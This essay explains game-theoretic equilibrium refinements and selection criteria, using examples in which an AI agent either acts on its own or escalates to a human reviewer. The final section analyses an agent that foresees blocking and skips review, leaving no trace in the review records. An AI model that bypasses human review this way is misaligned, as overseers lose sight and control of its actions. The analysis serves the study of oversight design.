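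G2 has no move after Act at which anything could go wrong, but we can add an operator who carries out the agent's action, prefers to do it properly, and slips with probability *h*. The game then has the same two SPEs as before, with the operator doing the job properly in each. *Lh* exceeds 2*e* in some sequences of noisy profiles and is smaller in others. Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence, so both SPEs are now trembling-hand perfect, and the refinement no longer rules out escalation.

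Whether a player allows for her own later mistakes can also change which equilibria survive. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on which of two options is good and vote on who will choose between them. If both vote for the same person, that person chooses. If each votes for the other, the good option is selected automatically, and if each votes for herself, a coin toss decides who chooses. Whoever chooses the bad option feels slightly worse about it than the other player. In the only equilibrium with admissible strategies, both players vote for themselves and would choose the good option. But in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the game tree, at least one player votes for the other, because at least one of them is no less likely than the other to choose the bad option by mistake.

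So trembling-hand perfection can select inadmissible strategies. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that this happens only when the test allows for mistakes at each node of the tree. If the players instead choose whole strategies at once, every perfect equilibrium is admissible. *Quasi-perfect* equilibrium, which Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, restores admissibility in the tree by having each player allow for the others' mistakes but not for her own later ones. Under quasi-perfection, if the agent in the extended G2 carries out its own action, the agent ignores *h* and only Act survives. If an operator carries out the action, both SPEs survive.

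### Beliefs at unreached points

Subgame perfection has little effect when players can't see earlier moves, because a subgame can't begin at a point where the mover is unsure what has happened. Suppose the rival in the market-entry game can enter in two ways, and the monopolist can't tell which one it chose. No subgame begins after entry, so the threat of a price war is again part of an SPE, even though it is still not credible.

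*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) deals with this by adding beliefs to the equilibrium. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the mover can't tell apart, and a belief assigns a probability to each node in it. A *sequential equilibrium* is a strategy profile and a set of beliefs that meet two requirements. Each player's strategy must be optimal at each of her information sets, given her beliefs there and the others' strategies. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for a sequence of noisy profiles converging to the equilibrium. Whatever the monopolist believes about how the rival entered, sharing pays more than fighting, so the threat to fight disappears.

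In G1 and G2 every mover knows which node she is at, so beliefs add nothing and both SPEs of each game are sequential equilibria. Selten's perfect equilibrium gives a different result for G2 because it requires the agent's choice to be optimal against the noisy profiles themselves, while Kreps and Wilson use the noise only to work out beliefs and then let the agent assume that the human will approve. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* shows that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, so they can differ only in special cases such as the tie in G2.

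In the stag hunt with exit, player 2 doesn't know whether player 1 chose A or B after entering, so player 2's information set has two nodes. Both of the game's SPEs are sequential equilibria. In the one where player 1 leaves, player 2 believes that player 1 would choose B after entering. This belief is consistent because player 1 might enter by mistake and then almost always choose B as planned.

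### Costly mistakes

Trembling-hand perfection allows any pattern of small mistakes, including implausible ones. Hillas and Kohlberg give an example from van Damme in which player 1 chooses Safe, X or Y. Safe ends the game. If player 1 chooses X or Y, player 2 then chooses L or R without knowing which. Each payoff pair gives player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
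| X | (4, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Y | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Safe because player 2 would answer X or Y with R. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if player 1 slips to Y more often than to X, since R is the better answer to Y. But Y is the worse mistake, because it gives player 1 a lower payoff than X whatever player 2 does.

Roger Myerson proposed a remedy in 1978. A noisy profile is ε-*proper* if, whenever one strategy is strictly worse for a player than another, she plays it with at most ε times the other's probability. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. The idea is that people take more care to avoid mistakes that hurt them more. In the example, Y must now be much rarer than X, so player 2 prefers L, and player 1 prefers X to Safe. The only pure proper equilibrium is (X, L).

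Escalation still fails in G2. Blocking an escalation lowers the human's payoff by 2, so Myerson's condition makes mistaken blocks very rare, but any positive probability of a block makes acting better than escalating. In G1 neither of the human's actions is a mistake, so the condition doesn't restrict them, and both SPEs are proper.

In the stag hunt with exit, Myerson's condition supports the equilibrium in which player 1 leaves. If player 2 would choose B, player 1 gets 0 from entering and choosing A and 3 from entering and choosing B. Entering and choosing A is the worse mistake, so the condition requires it to be much rarer, and player 2 has reason to respond to an unexpected entry with B.

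### Forward induction and stability

Player 2 could also assume that the entry was deliberate. Player 1 could have had 3.5 by leaving. Entering and choosing B can give her at most 3, so if she is rational and has entered, she must intend to choose A. Player 2 should then choose A as well, and player 1, foreseeing this, enters and gets 4. This reasoning, called *forward induction*, assumes that players' past choices were rational, whereas backward induction assumes that their future choices will be. It removes the equilibrium in which player 1 leaves, which survived every refinement discussed so far.

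Repeated deletion of dominated strategies gives the same answer. For player 1, leaving strictly dominates entering and choosing B. After that strategy is deleted, A weakly dominates B for player 2, and once player 2's B is also deleted, player 1 prefers to enter. The argument depends on the value of leaving. If leaving were worth only 2.5, player 1 might enter intending to choose either A or B, and player 2 could infer nothing from entry.

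In G1, the agent gives up a guaranteed payoff of 2 when it escalates, which makes sense only if it expects approval. By forward induction, the human can infer this expectation from the escalation. But the human gets 2 from either approving or blocking, so the human has no reason to do what the agent expects.

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) tried to capture these ideas in a single concept. They name three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing: backward induction, iterated dominance and *invariance*, which means that the solution should be the same for all equivalent game trees. Their concept applies to sets of equilibria. A closed set of equilibria is *strategically stable* if every slightly perturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. The nearby equilibrium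 must exist for every pattern of small mistakes, whereas Selten requires only one suitable pattern.

This explains why stability rules out leaving in the stag hunt with exit. Suppose player 1 enters by mistake, choosing A with probability *a* and B with probability *b*. After entry, player 2 prefers A if 4*a* > 3(*a* + *b*), that is, *a* > 3*b*. For such mistakes, player 2 chooses A, player 1 wants to enter, and no equilibrium is close to the one in which she leaves.

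In G2, every small perturbation makes the agent strictly prefer to act and the human strictly prefer to approve, so the only stable set contains just (Act, Approve). In G1, the human remains indifferent whatever mistakes we add. The human can keep approving while the agent escalates, or keep blocking while the agent acts, so each of the two SPEs is a stable set by itself.

Kohlberg and Mertens use sets of equilibria because in some games, no single equilibrium meets all their conditions.

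| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Top strictly dominates both Middle and Bottom. If we delete Bottom, L weakly dominates R, and the answer is (Top, L). If we delete Middle instead, R weakly dominates L, and the answer is (Top, R). A solution that respects both deletions has to include both equilibria. Player 2 gets 2 in each, but player 1 gets 3 in one and 2 in the other, so the solution doesn't determine player 1's payoff.

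The original definition also has technical faults. Hillas and Kohlberg cite an example by Faruk Gul in which a stable set doesn't produce the outcome of the game's only SPE. Hillas (1990) proposed a fix in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, but his proof that it satisfies forward induction contained an error. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer a later family of definitions by Mertens, which they think meets all the requirements.

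### Are the trembles arbitrary?

The verdict on G2 depends on which mistakes we allow, and game theory alone doesn't determine that. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss two results that make this worry more general. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine, and separately Philip Reny, considered players who treat a surprising move as evidence that the mover is irrational or has different payoffs. With such players, any equilibrium that is perfect when players choose whole strategies at once is self-enforcing, even if it violates backward induction. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine also showed that if a surprise can cast doubt on everyone's payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing, including the one that relies on the monopolist's threat.

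The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium face a similar objection. Kreps and Wilson claimed that every consistent belief could arise from some strategy profile, which would have given the technical condition of consistency a natural meaning. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), Kreps and Ramey showed that the claim is false and questioned the condition itself. Hillas and Kohlberg are less pessimistic, citing later work in which Kohlberg and Reny derive consistency from the assumption that watching other people play an identical game would not change a player's expectations.

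One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the trembles needn't stand for real mistakes. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) give perfect and proper equilibrium a foundation in the theory of individual decisions. In their account, a player ranks her hypotheses about the others by plausibility, and turns to a less plausible one only if her options tie under all the more plausible ones. In G2, the agent's main hypothesis is that the human will approve, in which case acting and escalating tie. Its next hypothesis is that the human will block, in which case acting is better. On this reading, perfection is itself a rule for breaking ties, and it conflicts with the escalation default. But something still has to determine the ranking, and an agent that considers a failed action more plausible than a mistaken block would break the same tie by escalating.

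In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten assumed that every possible mistake has the same small probability. In the extended G2, *h* then equals *e*, and the agent escalates if a failure would reduce its payoff by more than 2. Hillas and Kohlberg see no need for a universal assumption, because anyone who knows the error rates can write them into the game. The payoffs from acting and escalating are then 2 − *Lh* and 2 − 2*e*. These will rarely be equal, so backward induction usually gives a unique answer without any refinement.

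Real error rates also differ from trembles because they don't shrink to zero. Suppose an approved escalation in G2 gave the agent a payoff of 2.01. Every refinement would then select escalation, because 2.01(1 − *e*) exceeds 2 as *e* approaches zero. But it exceeds 2 only when *e* is below about 0.5%, so an agent facing a human who wrongly blocks one escalation in a hundred would do better to act.

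### Does the drawing of the tree matter?

Some refinements select different equilibria in two trees that seem to describe the same situation. In the game with Safe, X and Y, player 1 makes a single choice among three options, and (Safe, R) can be part of a sequential equilibrium if player 2 believes that a player who didn't choose Safe chose Y. In a second tree, player 1 first decides whether to take Safe and, if she declines, chooses between X and Y. The options and payoffs are the same, but a subgame now begins after she declines Safe. X strictly dominates Y in that subgame, so player 2 answers with L. Player 1 then declines Safe to get 4, so (Safe, R) can no longer be part of a sequential equilibrium.

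Proper equilibrium avoids this problem because it is defined using only the table of strategies and payoffs. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect in every tree with the same table. But adding a lottery over a player's existing strategies as a new option can change the proper equilibria, even though she could already randomise that way. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this a defect because the lottery doesn't alter anyone's incentives. Selten held instead that a table omits information the tree contains, so two trees with the same table can be different games.

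### Forward against backward induction

In the stag hunt with exit, backward and forward induction seem to conflict. Once player 1 has entered, the players face an ordinary stag hunt, in which (B, B) is an equilibrium. A theorist who judges each subgame only by what can still happen in it has no reason to rule out (B, B). Harsanyi and Selten took this position and rejected forward induction. On Selten's interpretation, an unexpected entry is a slip and doesn't indicate what player 1 will do next.

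Hillas and Kohlberg reply that backward induction often gives the same answer as forward induction once the tree is redrawn. Their argument uses a similar game but also applies to the stag hunt. In the redrawn tree, player 1 chooses A, B or a lottery after she enters. The lottery takes her back out with probability 0.9, for a payoff of 3.5, and commits her to A with probability 0.1. It adds nothing new, because she could have arranged the same odds by randomising at the start.

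The lottery gives player 1 an average payoff of 3.55 if player 2 chooses A and 3.15 if player 2 chooses B. Choosing B herself always gives her 3, so the lottery strictly dominates B. Player 2's choice therefore matters only if player 1 ends up playing A, so player 2 chooses A. Player 1 also chooses A, since 4 is more than 3.55, and she prefers entering to leaving. This is the only SPE of the redrawn game, and the same one that forward induction selected.

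The reply works only for someone who accepts invariance, and invariance can also count against ordinary backward induction. Hillas and Kohlberg describe another game by Mertens with perfect information and exactly one SPE, which gives both players 0. Adding two lotteries over existing strategies produces an equivalent game whose only SPE has a different outcome. If equivalent games must have the same solution, that solution has to include more than the original SPE, so invariance widens the choice here, although it narrows it in the stag hunt.

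### Where several equilibria remain

The table lists the pure SPEs that survive each refinement. Admissibility here means a single round of deletion.

| Refinement | G1 | G2 | Stag hunt with exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Both | Act | Both |
| Trembling-hand perfection | Both | Act | Both |
| Sequential equilibrium | Both | Both | Both |
| Proper equilibrium | Both | Act | Both |
| Strategic stability | Both | Act | Enter, then A |

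The results for G1 and G2 differ because only in G2 does the player's indifference depend on what someone else will do. The agent in G2 is indifferent only if it is sure the human will approve, so a slight doubt breaks the tie. The human in G1 moves last and gets 2 either way, so doubt about another player's move can't break the tie. Both SPEs of the apple game survive every refinement in the table for the same reason.

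Refinements also don't choose between equilibria in which every player would lose by deviating alone, because sufficiently small mistakes don't change anyone's best choice. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which two players each get 10 if both choose their first option, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Hillas and Kohlberg find the equilibrium that pays 1 unintuitive but accept that it is self-enforcing. The argument against it is based on payoffs rather than mistakes, since both players would prefer the other equilibrium.

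## Choosing an equilibrium by its payoffs

A theorist can compare payoffs to choose between an equilibrium that pays both players 10 and one that pays both 1, which refinements can't do. In a 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten made such comparisons part of a procedure for picking exactly one equilibrium in every game. Van Damme traces the procedure to three postulates: a theory of rational play should recommend a single strategy profile, no player should gain by departing from it, and the recommendation should depend only on the game's mathematical structure.

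The last postulate excludes custom, history and anything the players said beforehand. It also requires a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. Their payoffs are (3, 1) if they meet at one place, (1, 3) if they meet at the other, and (0, 0) if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, but choosing one would favour one player. Under the theory, each player therefore goes to her own favourite place with probability 3/4. Each gets 3/4 on average, which is less than the 1 she would get by always meeting at the place she likes less.

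For sequential games, the postulate implies that a subgame has the same solution wherever it occurs. We can solve the subgame on its own, replace it with the resulting payoffs and continue up the tree. This is why Harsanyi and Selten reject forward induction.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. In the stag hunt with exit, the subgame after entry has the equilibria (A, A), which pays each player 4, and (B, B), which pays each 3, so (A, A) payoff-dominates (B, B).

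*Risk dominance* compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. For two players with two strategies each, (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) if

*d*₁(A) × *d*₂(A) > *d*₁(B) × *d*₂(B),

where *d*ᵢ(A) is player *i*'s loss from switching alone when both were going to choose A, and *d*ᵢ(B) is the corresponding loss at (B, B). In the stag hunt, a player who deviates alone loses 1 at (A, A) and 3 at (B, B). The products are 1 and 9, so (B, B) is risk-dominant.

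The criteria therefore disagree about player 1's first move. She enters if the players follow payoff dominance and leaves if they follow risk dominance.

The products measure how confident a player has to be about the other's choice. If she thinks the other will choose A with probability *p*, then A is worth 4*p* and B is worth 3, so A is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. In a square whose sides show each player's probability of choosing A, A is the better reply for both players in 1/16 of the area and B in 9/16. These areas are in the same ratio as the products, and van Damme notes that comparing areas always gives the same result as comparing products.

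Harsanyi and Selten also derived the product rule from axioms. One axiom requires the selected equilibrium to stay the same if the payoffs change without changing anyone's best replies. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. Suppose we pay each player in the stag hunt a bonus of 2 whenever the *other* player chooses B. Players can't affect their own bonuses, so their best replies don't change. But (B, B) now pays 5 each and (A, A) still pays 4, so payoff dominance switches to (B, B). The products are still 1 and 9, so the product rule's choice does not change.

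In larger games, Harsanyi and Selten replace the product rule with a *tracing procedure*, in which players start from a rough guess about each other and adjust it until their plans and expectations agree. In the stag hunt, each player first imagines that the other already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns probability *z* to its being (A, A). She would choose A only if *z* were above 3/4. An opponent who doesn't know her *z* treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so expects her to choose A with probability 1/4. Since 1/4 is below the 3/4 threshold, both players plan B, and these plans already form an equilibrium. With more strategies, risk dominance doesn't always select an equilibrium, because three equilibria can dominate one another in a circle.

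### Trust and communication

When the criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, on the ground that rational players can trust each other to act in their common interest. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that players can't establish this trust by talking before they play. For example, in a stag hunt, (A, A) might pay 4 each and (B, B) 2 each, while a player who chooses B against A gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to choose B still wants the other to choose A, because that raises her own payoff from 2 to 3. She would promise to choose A whatever she intended to do, so the other player learns nothing from the promise.

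Harsanyi and Selten accepted in their postscript that free communication might not help. They concluded that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality must include it in the definition of rationality. That is a large assumption, since each player must also be confident that the others share the definition.

Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from these measures a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. Van Damme reports that this theory compares all the equilibria at once to find the least risky and makes no use of payoff comparisons. In the stag hunt with exit, selection without payoff dominance depends on the risk comparison, so player 1 leaves.

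Risk dominance requires less trust, and a model that van Damme built with Hans Carlsson in 1993 shows how it can arise from doubts about the payoffs. Suppose that A pays 4 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while B pays *x* + 1 against A and *x* against B. The players know only that *x* lies between −1 and 4, and each sees its value with a tiny error. A player who sees a value clearly below 0 chooses A, because A is then better whatever the other does, and one who sees a value clearly above 3 chooses B for the same reason. A player who sees a value just below 3 knows that the other may have seen one above 3 and chosen B, so she chooses B too. Repeating this reasoning extends the range where players choose B down from 3 and the range where they choose A up from 0, until the two ranges meet at 1.5. The risk-dominant equilibrium changes from (A, A) to (B, B) at the same point,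 so at *x* = 2 both players choose B even though they are almost certain that (A, A) would pay them more.

With more than two players, this model no longer always selects the same equilibrium as Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Suppose A yields 1 if all *n* players choose it and 0 otherwise, while B always yields *x*. Their tracing procedure selects A when (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ > *x*, and the model with noisy payoffs selects A when *x* < 1/*n*. With three players and *x* = 0.35, the tracing procedure selects A and the noisy-payoff model selects B, so "the safer equilibrium" has no single meaning outside the simplest games.

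People don't reliably follow either criterion. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes an experiment with a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose that equilibrium's strategy.

### Payoff comparisons in G1 and G2

In G1, the two pure SPEs have payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 1). Both players do better in (Escalate, Approve), so payoff dominance selects it, which the escalation default could not do. In G2, the SPEs have payoffs (2, 3) and (2, 0). The agent gets 2 in both, so neither equilibrium is better for both players. A weaker form of the criterion requires only that one player does better and neither does worse, and it selects (Escalate, Approve).

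The criterion favours escalation here only because of the specific payoffs. If the human's payoff from acting in G2 were 4 instead of 0, the weak form would select (Act, Approve), but under the escalation default the agent would still escalate. The agent also needs to know the human's payoffs to apply the criterion, but not to follow the default.

Trust remains a problem in G1, because the agent should escalate only if it thinks the probability of approval is above 2/3, and the human gains nothing by approving. A promise to approve wouldn't settle the matter, because the human would be indifferent between keeping and breaking it, and would prefer the agent to escalate (2 rather than 1) in either case.

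Risk dominance can't select an equilibrium in either game. It compares the products of the players' losses from deviating alone, and at each equilibrium at least one player would lose nothing, so all the products are zero.

Payoff dominance also comes late in Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure, and the earlier steps determine the result in both games. After adding equally likely mistakes, the procedure solves the last subgame separately. If a player in that subgame is indifferent between two actions whatever the others do, the procedure replaces the two actions with an even mixture of them. In G1 the human therefore approves half the time, so escalating is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to the agent, and the agent acts to get 2. In G2, mistaken blocks make escalating worth slightly less than 2, so the agent acts there too. The full procedure therefore selects acting in both games, whereas comparing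 the equilibria's payoffs directly selects escalating in both.

In games with more players, the result can also depend on whether we compare payoffs at the root or within a subgame. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game, giving everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose simultaneously between A and B. If both choose A, all three players get 2. If both choose B, players 1 and 2 get 3 and player 3 gets 0. If their choices differ, everyone gets 0.

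At the start of the game, everyone prefers the SPE in which player 3 continues and the others choose A, because it gives each player 2 rather than 1. But once player 3 has continued, players 1 and 2 both prefer (B, B). If we apply payoff dominance to their subgame first, we get (B, B), so player 3 ends the game and everyone gets 1. Van Damme concludes that discarding an equilibrium because everyone prefers another may be unjustified. He would rather model any opportunity to talk or cooperate as part of the game.

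Payoff dominance cannot select an equilibrium when the players' preferences over the equilibria conflict. In the apple game, the two equilibria pay (2, 0) and (1, 1), so each player prefers a different one.

### Evolution and learning

Players might also arrive at an equilibrium by trial and error, without a shared theory. In models of this process, members of large groups play a game repeatedly, strategies with higher payoffs spread, and occasional random changes, called mutations, introduce other strategies. Van Damme cites several such models from 1993 in which only the risk-dominant equilibrium of a simultaneous game survives in the long run. More combinations of behaviour lead to this equilibrium than to the others, so mutations are less likely to dislodge it.

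The results for sequential games are less uniform. *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1993) studies a process with random learning and rare mutations. In a class of games with perfect information, the long-run outcomes always include the SPE outcome, but they exclude other outcomes only under stringent conditions. In a class of games where a player can take an outside option, the long-run outcomes satisfy a forward-induction requirement, so the option can affect the evolutionary process even after the player has declined it.

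However, selection doesn't remove a bad plan at an unreached node, because the plan doesn't reduce the player's payoff. Hart (1999), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, gives an example with the same structure as the market-entry game. At first, every rival stays out because every monopolist would fight. Since nobody enters, monopolists who would share earn as much as those who would fight, and mutations can gradually make those who would share the majority. Rivals then begin to enter because it is profitable, and selection starts to favour sharing. In longer games, though, plans at several unreached nodes can drift at once, and an equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect can persist much of the time.

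Hart shows that large populations remove this problem. His model has a separate population at each node, and each individual always takes the same action. In every period, one individual in each population may switch to an action that currently pays more, or mutate to a random one. In a population of size *m*, a particular mutant has only about a 1/*m* chance per period of being the one who changes, so in a large population a mutant who leads play to an unusual node keeps doing so long enough that selection can act at that node too. As mutations become rarer and populations grow, almost everyone plays the backward-induction action almost all the time, even at nodes that play rarely reaches. The result requires *m* times the mutation rate to stay above a fixed positive number.

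It also assumes a unique SPE. Hart leaves open the case of several SPEs, suggesting only that the process would keep some of them, but his basic model is easy to apply to the two running examples. Humans in G1 get the same payoff whether they approve or block, so selection never affects them. Mutations produce each action equally often, which keeps about half of a large population approving. Escalating then yields about 1.5, and nearly all agents act. If mutations produced approval more than two-thirds of the time, nearly all agents would escalate. In G2, even one human who blocks makes acting slightly better than escalating. Selection in this model depends only on which action has the higher payoff, not on the size of the difference, so agents should move towards acting.

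These processes favour the equilibrium that best withstands random change. In both running examples, this may be the worse equilibrium for the human.

### Watching the other player prepare

Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, describes conditions under which players in a stag hunt reach the payoff-dominant outcome even if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant. Each player first prepares A or B, as a hunter might pack gear for stags or nets for rabbits. Each then gets a signal about what the other has prepared, and the signal is correct with a probability between 1/2 and 1. Finally, each decides whether to execute or revise. If both want to execute, they carry out their prepared actions. Otherwise, both prepare again, and the delay multiplies later payoffs by δ < 1.

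Each player gets *a* at (A, A) and *b* at (B, B). A player who plays B against A gets *d*, and one who plays A against B gets *c*. Kuhle assumes *a* > *d* > *b* > *c* > 0. The stag hunt with exit is just outside this range, because its *b* and *d* are both 3 and its *c* is 0.

Scouting alone doesn't select an equilibrium. If both players always prepare B and execute, neither gains by preparing A, because the other never does. Kuhle therefore adds trembles: in each round, a player prepares A with a small probability ε whatever she had planned. The other player can now *screen*. She prepares A every round, revises whenever the signal indicates B, and executes only when it indicates A. With perfect signals, this strategy is worth

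ε*a* / (1 − δ(1 − ε)),

which approaches *a* as δ approaches 1. If waiting is cheap enough, she prefers to wait for a rare tremble rather than settle for *b*.

The requirements can be demanding, because signals have to be wrong much less often than players tremble. One example has *a* = 4, *d* = 3, *b* = 2.9, *c* = 0.1, trembles in 1% of rounds, δ = 0.999 and another player who never revises. Kuhle's formula for imperfect signals then gives screening a value of about 3.35 when signals are 99.9% accurate, compared with about 2.9 from preparing B. At 99% accuracy the value of screening falls to about 1.95, because half the signals that indicate A are then false.

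Kuhle proves that, for any fixed ε, the probability that play ends in (A, A) approaches 1 in every equilibrium as signals become perfect and the payoff lost to delay approaches zero. The proof relies on trembles towards A. Small trembles towards B don't destabilize (A, A), because a player who prepares A still does better than *d* on average.

It also depends on each player's power to refuse. Aumann's players can only talk, so one who trusts the other may end up choosing A alone. In Kuhle's game, a player can back out after a bad signal. If either player can force execution at no cost, players lose this protection, and for small enough ε all the equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt return. If forcing costs more than *d*, nobody who has prepared B wants to force, and play again almost always ends in (A, A). For costs in between, the safe equilibrium can survive, but Kuhle leaves a full analysis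 to later work.

### Improving on an unknown equilibrium

Sometimes the people affected by a game don't play it themselves. They appoint delegates, and may have no idea which equilibrium the delegates would choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask whether the principals can still change the delegates' instructions so that every principal is sure to do at least as well. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*. Formally, let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play game G, and let *u* list the principals' own payoffs. A game G′ with restricted actions, and possibly different payoffs for the delegates, is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

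*u*(Π(G′)) ≥ *u*(Π(G)) with certainty, for every principal.

In their main example, two countries want the same desert. Each can demand it or give way, with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so delegates who follow the original payoffs will both raise one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war. If only one demands it, that country gets it. Nobody knows which outcome the delegates would reach.

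The principals can tell both delegates not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should demand or give way as they would have with armies. If the original game would have ended in war, the new one ends in a harmless clash. In every other case the principals do as well as before. The change makes a failure to coordinate less harmful, but it doesn't select an equilibrium.

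The argument needs several assumptions:

- The instructions are public and binding, and each applies only if the other principal gives the matching one. Otherwise a country could profit by secretly telling its delegate to raise an army.
- The delegates have no conflicting interests of their own, and can't make further commitments or delegate again.
- They never play a strictly dominated strategy, and removing such strategies doesn't affect how they play.
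- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The last assumption, that delegates treat equivalent games alike, matters most. It resembles Harsanyi and Selten's postulate that only the structure of a game matters, but it is weaker because it doesn't specify what delegates do in either game. Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. A game can also have several safe Pareto improvements, in which case the principals may have to choose among them.

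G1 and G2 are easier, because (Escalate, Approve) gives each player at least as much as any other outcome. Any binding instruction that guarantees this outcome is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, whatever the players would otherwise have done. In G1, binding the human to approve is enough, since the agent then strictly prefers to escalate. In G2, binding the agent to escalate is enough, since the human then strictly prefers to approve. The escalation default also makes the agent escalate in G2 if it is sure of approval, but a binding instruction would do so even if the agent had a slight doubt.

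## Friendly, hostile, random and fixed tie-breaking rules

A binding instruction can make a player do something that no SPE allows. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of a player who chooses whether to hand a coin to a rival, after which the rival can start a nuclear war. In the only SPE, the first player keeps the coin, because war would also hurt the rival and so the threat is not credible. If the rival can irrevocably commit to war unless she gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

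A tie-breaking rule is a much weaker commitment. It only determines which action a player takes when several are tied for best, so following it doesn't lower her payoff at the node where it applies. Any profile that backward induction produces with such rules is therefore an SPE of the original game. But the rule can still lower her payoff in the whole game, because it affects what others do earlier.

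### Four rules applied to G1 and G2

Under the *friendly* rule, an indifferent player chooses whichever of her best actions gives the other player the most. Under the *hostile* rule, she chooses the one that gives the other player the least. (With three or more players, the rule also has to specify whom she favours or harms.)

In G1, a friendly human approves, so the agent escalates, while a hostile human blocks, so the agent acts. In G2, the agent breaks the tie. A friendly agent escalates, which gives the human 3 rather than 0, and a hostile agent acts.

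Under the *random* rule, an indifferent player tosses a fair coin. In G1 escalating is then worth only 1.5 to the agent, so it acts, as it does under Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure. In G2 the agent escalates half the time, and the human gets 1.5 on average.

A *priority* rule ranks the actions in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and an indifferent player takes the highest-ranked of her best actions.

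| Rule | G1 | Payoffs in G1 | G2 | Payoffs in G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Escalate | (3, 2) | Escalate | (2, 3) |
| Hostile | Act | (2, 1) | Act | (2, 0) |
| Fair coin | Act | (2, 1) | Each half the time | (2, 1.5) on average |
| Alphabetical order | Escalate | (3, 2) | Act | (2, 0) |

In G2 the friendly rule gives the same result as the escalation default, but only because the human does better after an escalation. The agent has to know this to apply the rule, and the same is true of the weak form of payoff dominance.

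The payoffs under the random rule depend on when the human tosses the coin. Suppose the human in G1 tosses it in advance and tells the agent the result. Half the time the human is going to approve, so the agent escalates and the payoffs are (3, 2). Otherwise the agent acts and the payoffs are (2, 1). The average is (2.5, 1.5), so both players do better than when the human tosses the coin after the escalation.

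### Names, lists and the status quo

The alphabetical rule leads to escalation in G1 only because "Approve" comes before "Block". If the human's two buttons read "Permit" and "Decline", the same rule makes the human decline, and the agent acts. In G2, renaming the agent's first action "Proceed" makes the agent escalate, because "Escalate" now comes first. Neither change affects anyone's payoffs, so priority rules violate Harsanyi and Selten's postulate that a solution should depend only on a game's mathematical structure.

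Fixed rules are nevertheless common. Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games*, note that many planning and learning algorithms use a fixed order when several actions have equal estimated value, simply to ensure that one is selected. They also point out that when applicants with equal scores compete for a school place, a fixed list favours the same students every time, whereas a lottery treats them alike.

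Even random tie-breaking depends on how we describe the options. Suppose the human in G1 can approve by email, by phone or in person, with no difference in payoffs, and can block in only one way. A human who chooses at random among these four actions approves with probability 3/4. Escalating then gives the agent an expected payoff of 2.25, so it escalates. If there were only one way to approve, the agent would act instead.

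"Keep the status quo" is a priority rule that puts the existing state first. A human who leaves things as they are blocks an escalated action if it needs approval to go ahead, but approves it if it goes ahead unless the human objects. The payoffs may be exactly those of G1 in both cases. In G2 the result likewise depends on history, because an agent that has always handled such cases itself keeps acting, and one that has always referred them keeps escalating.

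### How a late rule changes earlier moves

A human reviewer might think it prudent to block whenever she sees no reason to prefer approval. In G1, once the agent has escalated, she gets 2 whether she blocks or approves. But the agent foresees the block and acts without review, which leaves her with 1 instead of 2. Since the agent never escalates, she never blocks anything, and the loss wouldn't show up in the records of reviewed actions.

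This happens because the agent gains by bypassing review. If a penalty reduced its payoff from acting to −1, it would escalate even to a reviewer who was sure to block, since 0 is better than −1. The human would then get 2 under either rule.

A hostile rule can also benefit the player who follows it. In the apple game, the responder gets one apple if she is hostile and none if she is friendly. The hostile rule works as a threat, just as the friendly rule works as a promise in G1. Both are credible because the player loses nothing by carrying them out.

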